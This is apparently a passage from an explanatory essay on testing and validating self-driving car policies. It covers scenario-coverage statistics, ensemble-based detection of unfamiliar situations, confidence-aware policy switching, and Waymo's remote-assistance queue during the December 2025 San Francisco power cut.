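Both measures treat a class as covered without checking how the policy drove in it. In the tree, a pedestrian counts as crossing if they are in the car's lane and no more than 10 metres ahead, whether the car is crawling or doing 50 kilometres an hour. The developer therefore has to vary speeds and distances within each class and count the failures. For about 5,000 classes, 3,000 runs each would take 15 million runs, or nearly five years of simulated driving at ten seconds per run. That is practical in a fast simulator, but it would not show whether the classes themselves are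 the right ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) compared existing test methods for effectiveness and validity and found that many lack one or both.

A single category of scenario, such as roadworks, can contain a lot of variety. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 because they had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred driverless Waymo cars from all California freeways on 11 November, after three of them entered an active closure near Burlingame. Waymo had already taken corrective action for similar incidents in May. It reported no injuries or collisions. The closure's layout may have differed from those the fix addressed, or the fix may have failed for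 another reason. Either way, correcting the known cases did not establish that the cars could handle roadworks in general.

### How many types of scenario are still missing?

Coverage measures need a list of categories, and the list may be incomplete. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, estimate how likely this is by treating it as a coupon collector's problem. In the classic version, someone buys packets that each contain a random football picture and wants to know how many it takes to complete the set. If picture i turns up with probability pᵢ, the average number of packets is

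E(X) = ∫₀^∞ (1 − Π (1 − e^(−pᵢ x))) dx

A developer does not know how many types of scenario are in the set. Hauer and colleagues therefore add one imaginary, undiscovered type with a small probability p_new, and scale down the other probabilities so that the total is still 1. They then simulate collecting samples many times to find how many it takes to see every type, including the imaginary one, with a chosen level of confidence. If the developer has more samples than that and no unknown type has appeared, the list probably includes every type with a probability of at least p_new.

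With 15 known types and a p_new of 0.001, 95% confidence required 2,991 samples, close to the 3,000 given by the rule of three. The two figures are close because the imaginary type was by far the rarest, so the others had almost always appeared by the time it did. Having 45 known types instead of 15 made hardly any difference. But when several known types were themselves very rare, with probabilities from 0.0001 to 0.0005, the number of samples rose to 46,007.

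In another of their examples, a developer has 50,000 samples from motorway driving. To rule out a missing type that has a probability of 0.0001, the developer needs 46,561 samples at 99% confidence, so the developer has enough. Ruling out a type ten times rarer takes 512,982 samples, so the developer would have to keep collecting.

The types that matter most may be even rarer. In the four-scenario table, wrong-way drivers make up about four in a million events. A developer who had never heard of them would need about 750,000 events, or 150 million miles, for a 95% chance of meeting one.

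The list may also be missing many types. Suppose 1,000 unknown types each have a probability of one in a million. After 50,000 samples, the developer would have found about 49 of them, and the remaining 951 would still account for almost one scenario in a thousand. The developer could at least tell from the steady arrival of new types that the list was incomplete.

Hauer and colleagues also assume that samples are independent and that the data come from everywhere the car will drive. They note that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains. A calculation based on fifty thousand samples from one city therefore can't support a claim about another city.

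### Noticing the unfamiliar

Some types of scenario will always be missing from practice, so it would help if the car could recognise a situation it has not practised. A single policy is often bad at this. Filos and colleagues describe two imitation policies that trained in one simulated town and achieved almost 100% success in another. At roundabouts, which neither had practised, they succeeded in 8% and 20% of drives.

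Filos and colleagues trained several models on the same task, each starting from different random parameters and learning from a different random sample of the expert's drives. The models tend to agree in familiar scenes because they have learned from similar examples. They may disagree in an unfamiliar scene because nothing in their training made them agree there.

For a possible path y in scene x, model k estimates how likely the expert would be to take it, written q_k(y | x). The measure of unfamiliarity is the variance of these estimates across the models:

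u(y) = Var_k [log q_k(y | x)]

Suppose three models give path A log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −6, and path B −3, −3 and −3.5. The variance is 5.6 for A and 0.06 for B. Path A has the better average, but according to one model the expert would be very unlikely to take it. The more cautious version of the method uses the maximin rule and chooses B, because B's lowest score (−3.5) is higher than A's (−6).

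The table gives success rates in three kinds of scene absent from training. The single model outperforms the other policy at roundabouts.

| Scene | Single model | Average of several models | Most pessimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 38% | 42% |

Using several models helped in all three, though the best version still failed at most roundabouts. Filos and colleagues also looked at 50 crashes for each method and found that the models' disagreement four seconds beforehand was a useful warning sign, whereas the single model's own estimate of likelihood was not. In a further version, when disagreement passed a threshold, the car asked an expert what to do, and its success rate rose as it learned from the answers.

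These experiments date from 2020, and driving policies have improved a great deal since then. But failure is still hard to predict, since AlignADV's predictor was wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Some systems also still call in an expert, as in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*.

Agreement between models does not prove that a situation is familiar. If the models receive only the positions and sizes of other vehicles, none of them can detect a school bus's stop signals, so they may agree and still be wrong. Models with the same training data and design can also make the same mistakes.

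False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a detector catches 99% of unfamiliar situations and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. If one situation in 10,000 is unfamiliar, about 100 of every 101 alarms will be false. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the car responds to an alarm.

### Using a learned policy only where it has proved better

One response to low confidence is to hand control to a different policy. *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) combines a learned policy with a rule-based one. The learned policy takes over only when the rule-based policy seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) presents a related method for identifying a learned policy's unreliable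 decisions and protecting the car from them.

Dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning, the method that Cao, Jiang and colleagues published in 2023, extends this to a car that keeps learning from the data it collects. Their aim is that more training should always improve driving or leave it no worse. To achieve this, the method relies on a worst-case estimate of the learned policy's performance instead of its average. A simple rule of this kind would be to use the learned policy in a situation only if

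average advantage − 1.645 × (spread / √n) > 0

where the advantage is how much better the learned policy scored than the default over n drives. The left-hand side is a lower limit on the true advantage, with about 95% confidence. Suppose the learned policy has been 2 points better on average, with a spread of 5 points. After 10 drives the lower limit is −0.6, so the default stays in control. After 40 drives it is 0.7, and the learned policy takes over.

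The 2023 method matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage of training, in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and was also demonstrated at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. Forgetting does less damage in such a system because the default policy does not change. However, results from an old version of the learned policy may not hold for a new one, so the developer has to keep checking its advantage over the default.

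The guarantee is only that the system does no worse than the default policy, so if the default policy hits a child, the system may too. The method also takes longest to help in the rarest situations. At the frequency in the four-scenario table, a system would need 80 million miles of real driving to encounter a child stepping out 40 times. A developer could simulate these encounters instead, but confidence would then depend on how realistic the simulated children are.

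### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

When neither policy is trustworthy, the car can slow down. This gives it more time to observe, and halving its speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. If the situation remains unclear, it can stop and ask a person, as Waymo's cars do with their remote assistants.

Each of these fallbacks has risks. A car that stops in a live lane can cause a crash or block an ambulance. A remote assistant can be wrong, as in the school-bus incident of 12 January 2026, or busy. Fallbacks therefore need practice too, in the conditions in which many cars will use them.

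Waymo's experience with floods illustrates the trade-off. In May 2026, the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and it updated the software. Another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars stopped at floodwater and blocked intersections (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Stopping was safer for the passengers than driving into deep water, but it created problems for other road users.

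### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars had encountered dark traffic lights before. They treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. Sometimes, though, a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

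Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that the first traffic lights failed at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At around 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Cars waiting for a reply stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

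The trouble could start suddenly because a queue begins to grow once requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer them. Suppose, with invented figures, that five assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle ten a minute. They can keep up with nine requests a minute, but at twelve the queue grows by two a minute and reaches 110 cars after 55 minutes. The newest request will then take 11 minutes to answer, even though no car has become worse at crossing an intersection.

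Waymo at first declined to say how many cars had stopped, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The filing later showed that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion, so dark traffic lights probably caused fewer than 1,593.

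The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 were in the area, so the figure must count stops. It also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with the remaining 4% in Waymo's filing. According to the city's records, at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. In its filing, Waymo mentioned two cars that emergency crews had to move, but declined to speculate about the wider effect on their work.

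The city's dispatchers, who could have reported the blocked roads, also had to wait in a queue. They called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how many remote assistants the company had per car or how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic.

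The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that a single car can handle a dark traffic light, but very weak evidence about the fleet, because they all came from the same power cut. That day provided only one independent test of whether the assistants could keep up, and they did not.

Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so cars there ask for confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue, but it removes some of the checks Waymo introduced as a precaution, so the cars need to be reliable enough without them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a Waymo manager at the March hearing could not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges.

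Similar blockages have happened in other conditions. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show, and others blocked key streets afterwards. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for companies to prove, before deploying their cars, that the cars can cope with large crowds and changing traffic.

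To practise for such events, a developer has to simulate the fleet, the remote assistants and the emergency line together, and vary the size of the power cut until something fails. The rule of three still applies, but each simulated power cut counts as one run, however many intersections the cars cross in it. The developer would need 59 different simulated power cuts without a blocked ambulance to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such events would block one. This conclusion also assumes that the simulated power cuts resemble the next real one.
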